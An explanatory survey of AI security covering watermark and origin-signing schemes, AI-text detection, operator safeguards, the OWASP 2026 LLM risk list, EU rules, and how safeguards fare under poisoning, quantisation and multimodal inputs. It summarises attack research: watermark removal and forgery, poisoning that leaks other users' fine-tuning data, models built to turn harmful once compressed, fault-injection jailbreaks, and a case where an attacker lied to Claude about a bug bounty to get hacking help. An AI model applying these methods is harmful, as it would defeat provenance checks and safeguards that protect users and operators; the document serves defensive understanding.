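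Suppose the favoured part is always half the vocabulary. If a text has $T$ words and $G$ of them are favoured, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

which measures how many standard deviations $G$ lies above the number expected by chance. In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 would be favoured, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If a marked text has 140, then $z = 40/7.07 \approx 5.66$. An unmarked text would score that high about once in 130 million times.

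Paraphrasing weakens the pattern because each replaced word stops counting as evidence, and so does the word after it, whose split depended on the original word. If someone replaces a random share $r$ of the words, the pattern survives at about $(1-r)^2$ of the positions, and $z$ is multiplied by the same factor.

| Words replaced | Favoured words expected, out of 200 | $z$ | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
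|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 5.66 | 1 in 130 million |
| 10% | 132 | 4.58 | 1 in 430,000 |
| 30% | 120 | 2.77 | 1 in 360 |
| 50% | 110 | 1.41 | 1 in 13 |

A school that treated a 1-in-360 result as proof would accuse many innocent students. Longer texts help only slowly, because $z$ grows with the square root of the length. With half the words replaced, the text would need 3,200 words to bring $z$ back to 5.66.

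The example also optimistically assumes that every word offers a choice. If half the words were forced, only about 120 would be favoured and $z$ would be 2.83 before any paraphrasing. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* as an example of text that leaves no choice of words for the watermark to use. For the same reason, the mark is sparse in code and may not register when Claude only corrects someone's grammar. A translation by Claude carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word.

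Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind has used on text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. It replaces the random numbers normally used to pick each word with numbers derived from a key and the preceding words, rather than raising the probability of a fixed set of words. Over many contexts, each word should therefore appear about as often as it would without the watermark.

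When Google watermarked some of Gemini's answers, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no significant difference between marked and unmarked answers. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports a complaint that any method which influences word choice must by definition make the writing worse, but this applies more to methods that boost favoured words than to Google's. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, says that quality suffers only in texts below about 150 words.

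### Marks in pictures and sound

In pictures and sound, software can change every pixel or sample slightly instead of choosing between words. Typically, developers train two networks together. An encoder $E$ adds the mark to a picture $x$, and a decoder $D$ learns to find it after a random alteration $g$, such as compression or cropping:

$$\min_{E,D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,g}\left[\ell\big(D(g(E(x)))\big) + \lambda\, d\big(x, E(x)\big)\right]$$

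The loss $\ell$ is high when the decoder fails to detect the mark, and $d$ penalises visible changes. Training also includes unmarked pictures so that the decoder doesn't learn to report a mark in every picture. The formula averages over alterations, so the mark should survive ordinary handling, but training doesn't guarantee that it will survive the worst alteration an attacker could find.

SynthID is the largest deployed example. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark that Google adds to finished images. By then, Google had used it on over ten billion images and video frames. For audio, Google converts the sound into a spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time), adds the watermark to the spectrogram, and converts the result back into sound.

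Some researchers instead hide a pattern in the noise a diffusion model starts from. This "semantic" mark affects the picture's composition, so small pixel changes don't erase it. However, only the generator's operator can add it.

### Signed records of origin

Camera makers and photo-editing software use C2PA, an open standard for recording a file's origin. The software computes a short fingerprint of the file and uses a private key to sign it, together with a note on how the file was made. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Anthropic attaches these records to supported files that Claude makes, including PNG and JPEG images. The record includes Claude's involvement but not the user's identity.

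A signed record gives much stronger evidence than a watermark while it stays attached to the content, because nobody can realistically forge the signature without the key. But it is also much easier to lose, since screenshots don't include it and many websites strip such data from uploads.

A signing device with a flaw can attach a genuine signature to false information. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its C2PA certificates after a photographer found that one of its cameras, in multiple-exposure mode, would sign a picture made from an image the camera hadn't taken.

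### Judging content that has no mark

Detectors such as Pangram look for habits of style, including AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly". They work without the model developer's cooperation, so they are the only option when an operator doesn't mark its output. But people can have the same habits. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Detectors have since improved a lot. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium-length and long passages.

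Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive a limit on all such detectors. Let $\text{TV}$ be the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

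At a distance of 0.2, the limit is 68%, not far above chance. But the formula doesn't give the distance for any actual model. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied the same year, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, that the distance grows as the detector sees more text, so detection stays possible unless the two kinds of text are exactly alike. The good results on longer passages fit that reply. A watermark avoids much of the problem by deliberately increasing the distance for anyone who has the key.

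### Removing a mark

Wang and Luan write removal as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker has marked content $\tilde{x}$ and looks for a change $U$ that solves

$$\max_{U} \; \Pr\left[D(U(\tilde{x})) = 0\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(U(\tilde{x}), x) \ge \tau, \quad C(U) \le B$$

Here $D = 0$ means the detector finds no mark, $S$ measures how close the result is to the unmarked content $x$, $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable similarity, and the cost $C$ must not exceed the budget $B$. Without the similarity condition, the problem would be trivial, because a blank page would satisfy $D = 0$. For text, $S$ has to compare meanings, because a good paraphrase may share few words with the original.

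Many claims that a mark is robust rest on tests with compression, resizing and the like. In their survey of protections for pictures, which covers marks of origin as well as artists' protective changes, Zhang and colleagues found that most developers had tested against fixed or only weakly adaptive attackers. Researchers who targeted the marks did much better in 2025:

- **Text:** Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, trained small open-weight models to paraphrase marked text. These evaded every watermark in the study, including ones they hadn't trained against, after less than seven hours of training on a graphics processor.
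- **Images:** The winners of a removal contest at the NeurIPS conference removed 95.7% of the marks with little loss of quality. *UnMarker*, an attack by Kassis and Hengartner that needs no access to the detector, left even the most resistant scheme with a detection rate of 43%.
- **Audio:** Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, in *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, tried 22 kinds of attack on nine schemes. No scheme withstood them all.
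- **Video:** *VideoMarkBench* tested four methods against 12 kinds of alteration and found serious weaknesses to both removal and forgery.

Most of these tests used published research schemes, so they don't give a removal rate for the marks on Gemini's or Claude's output. There is less evidence from 2026. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers released removal tools within days of Anthropic's announcement. One passed 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which shows interest in the tool but not whether it works. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the mark, while light editing probably doesn't.

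Operators also have to decide who may use the detector. Journalists and teachers need access to check content for the mark, but if the detector is public, an attacker can keep altering a picture until the detector stops finding the mark. Google added a SynthID check for images to its Gemini app in November 2025, and Anthropic has promised a detection service for Claude's text.

### Forging a mark

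A forger instead tries to put a mark on content that the operator's model never produced, which could embarrass the operator or make a genuine photograph look fake. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker could query a marked model, work out roughly which words its key makes more likely, and then write marked text without the key. The attack cost under $50 and succeeded over 80% of the time on average. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could copy a semantic mark onto other pictures using only one marked picture and an unrelated image generator.

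Robustness also allows an even simpler forgery. Suppose someone changes three words in the marked 200-word text from the example so that it libels a politician. At most six positions lose the pattern, $z$ falls only from 5.66 to about 5.5, and the detector still attributes the text to the model. A mark that survives edits can't show who made them. By contrast, any change to the signed content invalidates a C2PA signature. Using both makes sense for files, but copied and pasted plain text has nowhere to keep a signature.

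### Can any watermark resist every attack?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, proves that strong watermarks, which nobody can remove without noticeably lowering the output's quality, are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an output is a good answer to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, over many steps, can lead to almost any other good answer.

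The attacker then makes one small change after another and keeps those that don't lower quality. After enough steps, the result is close to a random good answer to the prompt. A detector with few false alarms can't flag most good answers, so it probably won't flag this one. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme.

The second assumption is more doubtful because small changes to a long proof, for example, may never lead to a different proof. The theorem also preserves only the output's quality as an answer to the prompt, which is a weaker condition than the similarity required in Wang and Luan's formula. It therefore applies best to a student who wants any decent essay, and less well to a propagandist who needs one particular fake photograph to stay recognisably the same. The image tests suggest the propagandist would often succeed anyway.

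A common reply is that a mark can be useful without stopping a determined attacker. Most people who post generated pictures aren't trying to hide anything, and a mark lets a platform label those pictures automatically. Developers can also use marks to keep their own models' output out of new training data. This seems right, provided that people conclude almost nothing from a missing mark. Finding a mark is good evidence that a model was involved, although it doesn't show whether the model wrote the content or heavily edited it.

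### Open-weight models

In most text watermarking, the software that picks each token adds the pattern. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls that software and can leave the watermark out, just as they can leave out a filter. They can also leave their files unsigned.

A developer could instead train the model so that its weights produce marked output by themselves. The first draft of the EU's code suggested this for open-weight models, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested existing methods in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) and found that the marks didn't survive common modifications such as fine-tuning, merging two models or storing the weights at lower precision. People make these changes for ordinary reasons, so a mark could disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

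### Labelling duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act made marking AI-generated content a legal duty in 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to compliance, separates the duties of providers, who supply a generative system, from those of deployers, who use one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gave providers of older systems four extra months, until 2 December 2026.

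| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems first marketed on or after 2 August 2026 | Put machine-readable marks on generated audio, images, video and text | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of systems marketed earlier | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| Deployers | Disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text on matters of public interest published without human review or editorial control | 2 August 2026 |

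The European Commission lists source code and short sequences of letters or numbers among the outputs that need no mark. The law firm Cobalt explains that content in circulation before 2 August doesn't need one either.

The code generally asks companies to combine signed records with hidden watermarks because no single technique is currently enough, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes. According to the press-standards body IPTC, companies that sign the code also agree to keep existing origin data when their systems transform someone's file, and to forbid users from deliberately stripping it. Signing the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as technically feasible", so a provider doesn't break the law merely because a skilled attacker can remove its mark.

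## What must operators do once a model is in service?

Besides marking output, an operator must choose the software around the model, decide who may use it and how much, and find and fix whatever goes wrong. None of these safeguards is in the weights, so anyone who runs a downloaded open-weight model has to provide their own.

### Checking weights and software

Few operators build everything they run. SC Media reports that OWASP counts other companies' models, training data and adapters (small sets of extra weights) as part of the supply chain, along with ordinary software. An attacker who alters any of these does not need to trick the model afterwards.

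*Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) describes a March 2026 case in which a group called TeamPCP hid a malicious program in builds of LiteLLM, which connects applications to language models, and of Trivy, a security scanner. The program stole passwords and keys, and the stolen keys gave access to cloud accounts and code repositories, including any AI systems those accounts controlled.

Lee lists three defences. A software bill of materials names every component, so operators can quickly find out whether they use a compromised one. A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. A signature doesn't help if the attacker gets into the publisher's build process, because the publisher then signs the altered file. Reproducible builds can catch that, since several people compile the same source code separately and compare the results.

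Weights are harder to check, because the equivalent of a reproducible build would be to repeat the training. A signature on a weights file shows that it is the file the developer released, but not that the training data was unpoisoned. Operators can at least avoid older file formats that can run code when loaded. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only data, though the weights may still contain a backdoor.

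### Tiered access

Attackers can lie about why they want a model's help. In a case Lee cites, one person used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into ten Mexican government bodies. The attacker told Claude the work was for a bug bounty programme, in which organisations pay people to find security flaws. A genuine participant could have typed the same thing, so an operator has to check such a claim outside the conversation.

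Anthropic's release of 9 November 2026 does this by offering the same underlying model in two versions, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 people who send a certain hacking question to the public version is a criminal, compared with one in 10,000 at vetted organisations. Blocking the question turns away 99 honest people for each criminal among public users, and 9,999 at vetted organisations. The same filter can therefore be reasonable for the public but wasteful for vetted organisations, even if it works equally well on both groups.

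When vetted organisations get a less restricted version of a model, the weak point becomes the customer's account rather than the wording of the request. A criminal who steals an organisation's key, or works there, gets that version. Such theft is common. Lee cites an operation in which decoy servers set up by the company Pillar Security recorded about 972 attack sessions a day for 40 days, and thieves first used a credential within nine minutes. Keys for the less restricted version should therefore expire quickly, and the operator should watch those accounts more closely, which is feasible because there are fewer of them.

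### Monitoring, bans and repairs

A single suspicious prompt could come from a curious researcher or begin an attack. Lee therefore looks at whole sessions, including how often the model refuses, how regularly requests arrive and how prompts change. Bots tend to send requests at more even intervals than people do.

No company has published labelled data on real misuse, so Lee wrote a simulation of an AI service in which 98% of sessions were harmless, and trained a detector on it. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve:

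$$\text{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 \text{precision}(r)\, dr$$

Recall $r$ is the share of malicious sessions that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged sessions that are malicious. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.02 here. Lee's detector scored 0.993 against the true labels, but only 0.313 against the late and partly wrong labels that a company's safety team would realistically have.

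The high score is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on real traffic, because it only had to learn patterns that Lee had put into the simulation. The gap between the scores is more useful. Suppose a service has 100 malicious sessions and its staff have confirmed only 30 of them. A detector that flags all 100 and nothing else would appear to be wrong about 70 of them. A company that tunes its detector to match its own records could therefore train it to ignore misuse that the staff have missed.

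The detector was also poor at telling types of misuse apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect for every type, it scored 0.295 when it chose the most likely type and 0.489 with adjusted thresholds. The type matters because it affects how the operator should respond. A stolen key needs replacing, but if someone copies the model's abilities, the operator may need to ban them and consult a lawyer.

Bans work only if opening a new account requires payment or proof of identity. The copying campaigns that Anthropic described used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so losing one would hardly have mattered. Bans based on weak evidence also hurt honest customers, and Lee notes that a real researcher can look like someone copying a model. Slowing down a suspicious account or asking for identification does less harm than a ban if the suspicion is wrong.

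An operator can repair a system within hours by revoking a key or changing a filter, while retraining the model takes much longer. But a quick repair often stops only the attack that prompted it. UK AISI expected this when OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks the institute had found in GPT-5.6. Testers should therefore try new variations of the attack on the repaired system and check that it hasn't started refusing harmless requests.

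### Requests that cause too much work

An attacker can target a model's availability with very few requests. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic, with attacks that use a normal-looking input to make the model do far more work than usual. It cites a case in which one innocuous-looking prompt made a reasoning model write tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The final answer may still be correct, so a monitor that checks only answer quality could miss the attack.

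A limit on tokens per minute protects a service better than a limit on requests, which does little against an attacker whose requests each use many tokens. Suppose each account may send 60 requests a minute, and an ordinary request uses 500 tokens. An ordinary customer would then use at most 30,000 tokens a minute, but an attacker whose requests use 30,000 tokens each could use 1.8 million without breaking the limit. A cap of 50,000 tokens a minute would not affect the ordinary customer and would stop the attacker during the second request.

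Gu and colleagues call such a cap a work budget, and stress that it has to apply before the step that takes the most computation. Software that finds objects in a picture, for instance, first proposes many possible outlines and then compares them to remove duplicates. Ten times as many outlines can require about 100 times as many comparisons. A limit on how many objects the software reports would come too late, because it has already made the comparisons. Similarly, a limit on the length of a chatbot's visible answer doesn't restrict the reasoning before it.

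Extra work doesn't always bring a service down. If the attacked step normally takes a share $s$ of the response time, and the attack makes that step $A$ times as long, the whole response takes

$$1 + s(A-1)$$

times as long. With $A = 20$, the response takes about 18 times as long if the step is 90% of the total, but less than twice as long if it is 5%. Gu and colleagues point out that the outcome also depends on spare capacity, existing time limits and whether delayed requests pile up, none of which shows in a test of the model alone.

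Agents need further limits because one request can set off hundreds of operations, including calls to paid services, according to Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security in ReversingLabs' account of the OWASP list. Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, time limits, and a switch that halts abnormal use before it spreads.

All these caps also restrict some legitimate work, such as hard problems that need long reasoning. If a planted web page causes an agent's excessive usage, a budget for each user protects other customers, but the victim still loses their own allowance.

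### The OWASP list of August 2026

OWASP ranks this kind of attack, which it calls "unbounded consumption", sixth in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It rose from tenth the year before, the largest climb of any entry.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Disclosure of sensitive information | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency (an agent has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs) | 6 |
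| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Exposure of hidden context, such as system prompts | 7 |
| 9 | Weaknesses in document search and memory | 8 |
| 10 | Improper handling of the model's output | 5 |

Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. According to ReversingLabs, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents for this edition from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Classifiers then sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. OWASP (2026) confirms in its announcement that it tested practitioners' expertise against thousands of real incidents.

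The vote and incident rankings differed most on two risks. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

With these weights, the vote nearly always wins. Suppose both parts run from 0 to 1 and the final score is

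$$0.75 \times \text{vote} + 0.25 \times \text{incidents}$$

A risk with the highest possible vote and no incidents would score 0.75. A risk with the highest possible incident score would need a vote above 0.67 to overtake it. ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders weighted votes this heavily so that one unusual year of data wouldn't override the practitioners.

### Why does prompt injection have so few incidents?

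OWASP attributes the low count to successful defence, telling Infosecurity Magazine in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clear cases reach public databases. This is possible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried prompt injection or victims rarely reported it. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet that risk ranks high in both the vote and the incident record, so effort alone doesn't explain the difference.

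Reporting bias probably explains much of it. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products, whereas prompt injection is a weakness of language models in general. The victim may also never find out, as in the attacks on agents that left no trace in the final answer. And if an injection makes an agent leak a file, whoever records the incident may list it only as a leak. The databases are also biased in the other direction, because many of their entries are flaws that researchers found before anyone exploited them. Some of the 7,714 records are therefore not incidents in the strict sense.

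Practitioners may also pay too much attention to prompt injection. Iyer and colleagues found that research on attacks clusters around a few topics, and people who work on a problem every day are likely to rank it highly. Some have a commercial interest as well. Steve Wilson, who co-led the list, is an executive at the security company Exabeam (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*), and several security companies are among the project's sponsors, according to OWASP's announcement.

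Experiments support the top ranking better than the incident data do. Persistent attackers have hijacked even the most resistant models, and the possible damage grows with an agent's permissions. However, this evidence doesn't show how often such attacks happen in practice. Counts of blocked attempts, or of incidents in services with and without defences, would test OWASP's explanation more fairly. Until someone publishes them, an operator can sensibly use the ranking to decide what an agent may do, but should expect wrong answers to cause more everyday problems than hijacking does.

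OWASP's main advice is that operators should assume someone will fool the model and design the surrounding system to limit the damage. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, agrees in principle but, according to ReversingLabs, worries that companies will respond by adding ever more approval steps. An agent behaves differently each time it runs, so nobody can approve all its behaviour in advance, and Maccherone would rather invest in noticing failures and correcting them quickly. This works only for mistakes an operator can undo, so it doesn't help with a payment that has already left the account.

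### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for systems with high-risk uses. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market before then must comply by 2 August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

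A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use safeguards, such as staged access for vetted users, that can withstand jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning. Each company defines the level of risk it considers acceptable, but the code sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

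The Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, to be accurate, robust and secure. It lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality among the threats. The 2026 amendment that gave older systems more time to add marks also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

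Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers products with digital parts, including software. Since 11 September 2026, Constantin reports, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn the authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. But the law governs products, not how customers use them. If a company gives an agent access to its whole payment system and the agent empties an account because of instructions injected through an email, the agent's software may have no flaw to report.

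### Which rules include a test that a system could fail?

American commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI). In December, Reuters reported that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

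Technical standards could supply the missing detail. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free guide to AI security, says it shaped both the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. Like NIST's risk management framework, ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on threats and sets no pass mark. The draft EU standard matters more because a company that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

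| Rule | Binding? | What can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Whether the developer tested against attacks, but the Act sets no maximum success rate |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | No | Reporting deadlines, and thresholds that each company sets itself |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 | Depends largely on standards that are still in draft |
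| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Whether the manufacturer reported within 24 and 72 hours |
| White House accord | No | Whether a company has a safety team and an auditor |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | No | Nothing with a pass mark |

An operator can break several of these rules by missing a deadline or skipping a test, but none of them sets a maximum attack success rate. A rule that set one would need to state who attacks, what they can see and how many attempts they get. For example, an outside team could get 500 adaptive attempts per test case against the service as customers use it, and the service would fail if the team succeeded in more than 2% of cases.

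Regulators have good reason to hesitate, since developers would tune their systems to any published set of attacks. But a rule could set the procedure and the pass mark while letting the attackers choose their methods. The pass mark would have to vary with the use, because a 2% failure rate might be tolerable for a shopping assistant but not for an agent that can make bank transfers.

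## Do protections carry over between stages and modalities?

A passing test result would apply only to the version of the system and the kind of content tested. Operators then compress the model, customers fine-tune it, and developers train it to handle images and speech. Wang and Luan want researchers to study the risks from all these changes as one connected problem.

### When one attack changes another

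Poisoning can make a model leak more of its training data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) consider a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from many users, one of whom is an attacker who wants to recover the others' questions. For each question they contribute, the attacker adds a second example in which someone asks for a question on a topic, such as matrices, and the reply is the attacker's question. The model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including other users' questions. Once the model is deployed, the attacker requests questions on about 400 topics and reads the replies.

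When an attacker added 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 ordinary ones, the share of other users' questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% in one model and from 1.9% to 5.9% in another. A privacy test on a cleanly trained model would have understated the leak by a factor of three or more. The best filter tested missed most of the poison. However, the main experiment trained the models to predict the questions as well as the answers, which makes memorising the questions more likely, and a developer can train on the answers alone.

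Furukawa and Oprea also cite a 2024 study by Panda and colleagues, which found that poisoned pretraining data can make a model leak more personal details from the data later used to fine-tune it. This can happen even if the company doing the fine-tuning has checked its own data carefully.

A backdoor can also work against someone who copies a model. In *HoneypotNet*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) replaced the last layer of an image classifier with one that slightly distorted the output probabilities but still ranked the right label first. When a certain pattern covered the picture, a copy trained on those probabilities chose a particular label 57–92% of the time, depending on the dataset and the copying method. The owner can use this backdoor to prove the theft or to sabotage the copy.

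Wang and Luan cite this as a case of one attack weakening another. But the defence doesn't stop anyone from making the copy, and it relies on probabilities for a fixed set of labels, which a chatbot's customers don't normally get. The nearest equivalent for language models is to alter the text. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reworded a model's reasoning before showing it to customers. This made the reasoning much less useful for training a copy, kept the answers correct and could leave a detectable mark in the copy. But *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting a language model's output and found that most gave limited protection even against the simplest copier.

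### What compression does to safeguards

Operators often compress a model so that it runs on smaller computers. The usual method, quantisation, rounds each weight $w$ to a multiple of a step size $s$:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

Compressing a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they need to about a quarter, but each weight can then take only 16 possible values for a given step size. An operator who checks only that the compressed model still writes well may not notice that it now answers requests it used to refuse.

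*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six small open-weight models in a range of formats. For each format, the table shows the largest change in refusal rate among the models, as scored by a judge model.

| Format | Bits per weight, roughly | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 points |
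| Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 points |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 points |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 points |

The rounding method seems to matter more than the number of bits, since three of the formats use about 4 bits and only two of them did serious damage. In seven of the 11 models compressed with AWQ or GPTQ, text quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by at least 12 percentage points.

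*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports milder effects from compressing Qwen3-4B, a newer small model. Plain 4-bit rounding raised its compliance with deceptive requests from 42.7% to 53.7% and with unsafe ones from 14.7% to 19.0%, while its truthfulness score hardly changed. The second increase is only 13 more answers out of 300, which could be chance. AWQ, which did so badly in Kadadekar's study, slightly reduced compliance with unsafe requests here. On an even smaller model, 42% of the replies after compression were repetitive nonsense, which makes the apparent 21-point rise in compliance hard to interpret.

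*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also finds that earlier studies disagree about whether quantizing a model after training, which rounds its numbers to lower precision, weakens its safeguards. Quantizing during training tends to weaken them more consistently.

Attackers can also exploit compression. Kadadekar cites work by Egashira and colleagues on models that behave well at full precision but turn harmful when compressed. A user who tests only the original download would miss this. Agnihotri and colleagues tried a weaker version of the attack that leaves the weights unchanged and instead uses a string of text meant to be obeyed only by the compressed model. On new requests, the string raised the compressed model's compliance only from 44.1% to 46.2%.

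Compressing a model sometimes makes it harder to attack. In *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, Fouda (2025) made up to 25 direct changes to a model's stored weights, as someone tampering with the hardware might. The attack succeeded over 80% of the time on 16-bit models and under 20% of the time on models in an 8-bit format called FP8. But when the tampering happened before compression, compressing the model to 8-bit formats changed the success rate by less than 5%. Operators therefore need to test the exact version that customers will use.

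### From text to images, speech and video

Refusals learned from text carry over only partly to images. *MMAligner* (2026) compared how often models refused unsafe requests in plain text and equivalent requests that combined text with an image. With an image, the refusal rate fell by an average of 31.6% across four open models. It also fell for two closed models, by 26.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and 22.1% for Gemini-3-Flash. *MMAligner* attributes the drop to a failure of the safeguard, not to trouble reading the images.

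The internal signal for refusal seems to carry over better than the behaviour does. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found patterns of activations that accompany refusals of text, and strengthened them while models processed images and video. This worked without any new training, and raised Qwen3-VL's refusals of video jailbreaks by 59.4%. One explanation is that the model has a general way to refuse, but images and video trigger it too weakly.

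For speech, the argument is partly mathematical. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) considers a model that represents a spoken sentence and its written version in nearly the same way. Suppose the internal representations of spoken inputs and those of the matching written inputs have distributions that differ by at most $\delta$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A standard inequality then limits the gap between the probabilities of an unsafe answer:

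$$|p_{\text{audio}} - p_{\text{text}}| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}$$

With $\delta = 0.02$, a jailbreak's success rates in text and speech differ by at most 10 percentage points, so one that works 60% of the time in text works at least 50% of the time in speech. The limit becomes useless once $\delta$ reaches 2. *The Alignment Curse* concludes that jailbreaks will transfer more easily as developers bring speech and text closer together inside their models.

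The same inequality applies to safeguards. If a model gives unsafe answers to only 5% of written requests, it can't give them to more than 15% of spoken ones. Closer representations are therefore a disadvantage mainly for a model whose text safeguards are weak. The argument compares inputs with the same meaning, so closer representations don't help against an attack that has no written equivalent, such as a sound or picture whose numerical values were optimised individually.

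### Where the evidence is strong, thin or absent

All of these experiments on pictures, speech and video used models that interpret content and reply in text. Han and colleagues find that most documented multimodal attacks target such models, and warn that the results aren't evidence about models that generate pictures, music or video. For example, a method that makes a chatbot refuse to discuss a dangerous photograph may do nothing to stop an image generator from producing a similar image.

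Most direct tests of safeguards for generators of other media concern still images. Han and colleagues found one example for music, in which developers trained only on licensed recordings and then listened for copied passages among the closest matches. Han and colleagues also rated the maturity of general testing for six kinds of generator. None got the highest rating, and video got the lowest for all three properties rated, including robustness. TrustGen has no benchmark for video or audio generators, though Huang and colleagues discuss both.

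The table applies the same question to each stage. "Strong" means several studies have measured attacks or safeguards. "Thin" means only a few have, or the studies cover a small part of the problem. "Absent" means none of the studies discussed so far tests the combination, though other studies may have.

| Content | Training | Inference | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Strong | Strong | Strong |
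| Images, interpreted | Thin: filters for poisoned data | Strong | Thin: agents that read screenshots |
| Images, generated | Strong: poisoning and concept erasure | Thin: attacks on erased concepts | Strong for watermarks, thin for filters |
| Speech and other audio, interpreted | Absent | Thin: transfer from text | Absent |
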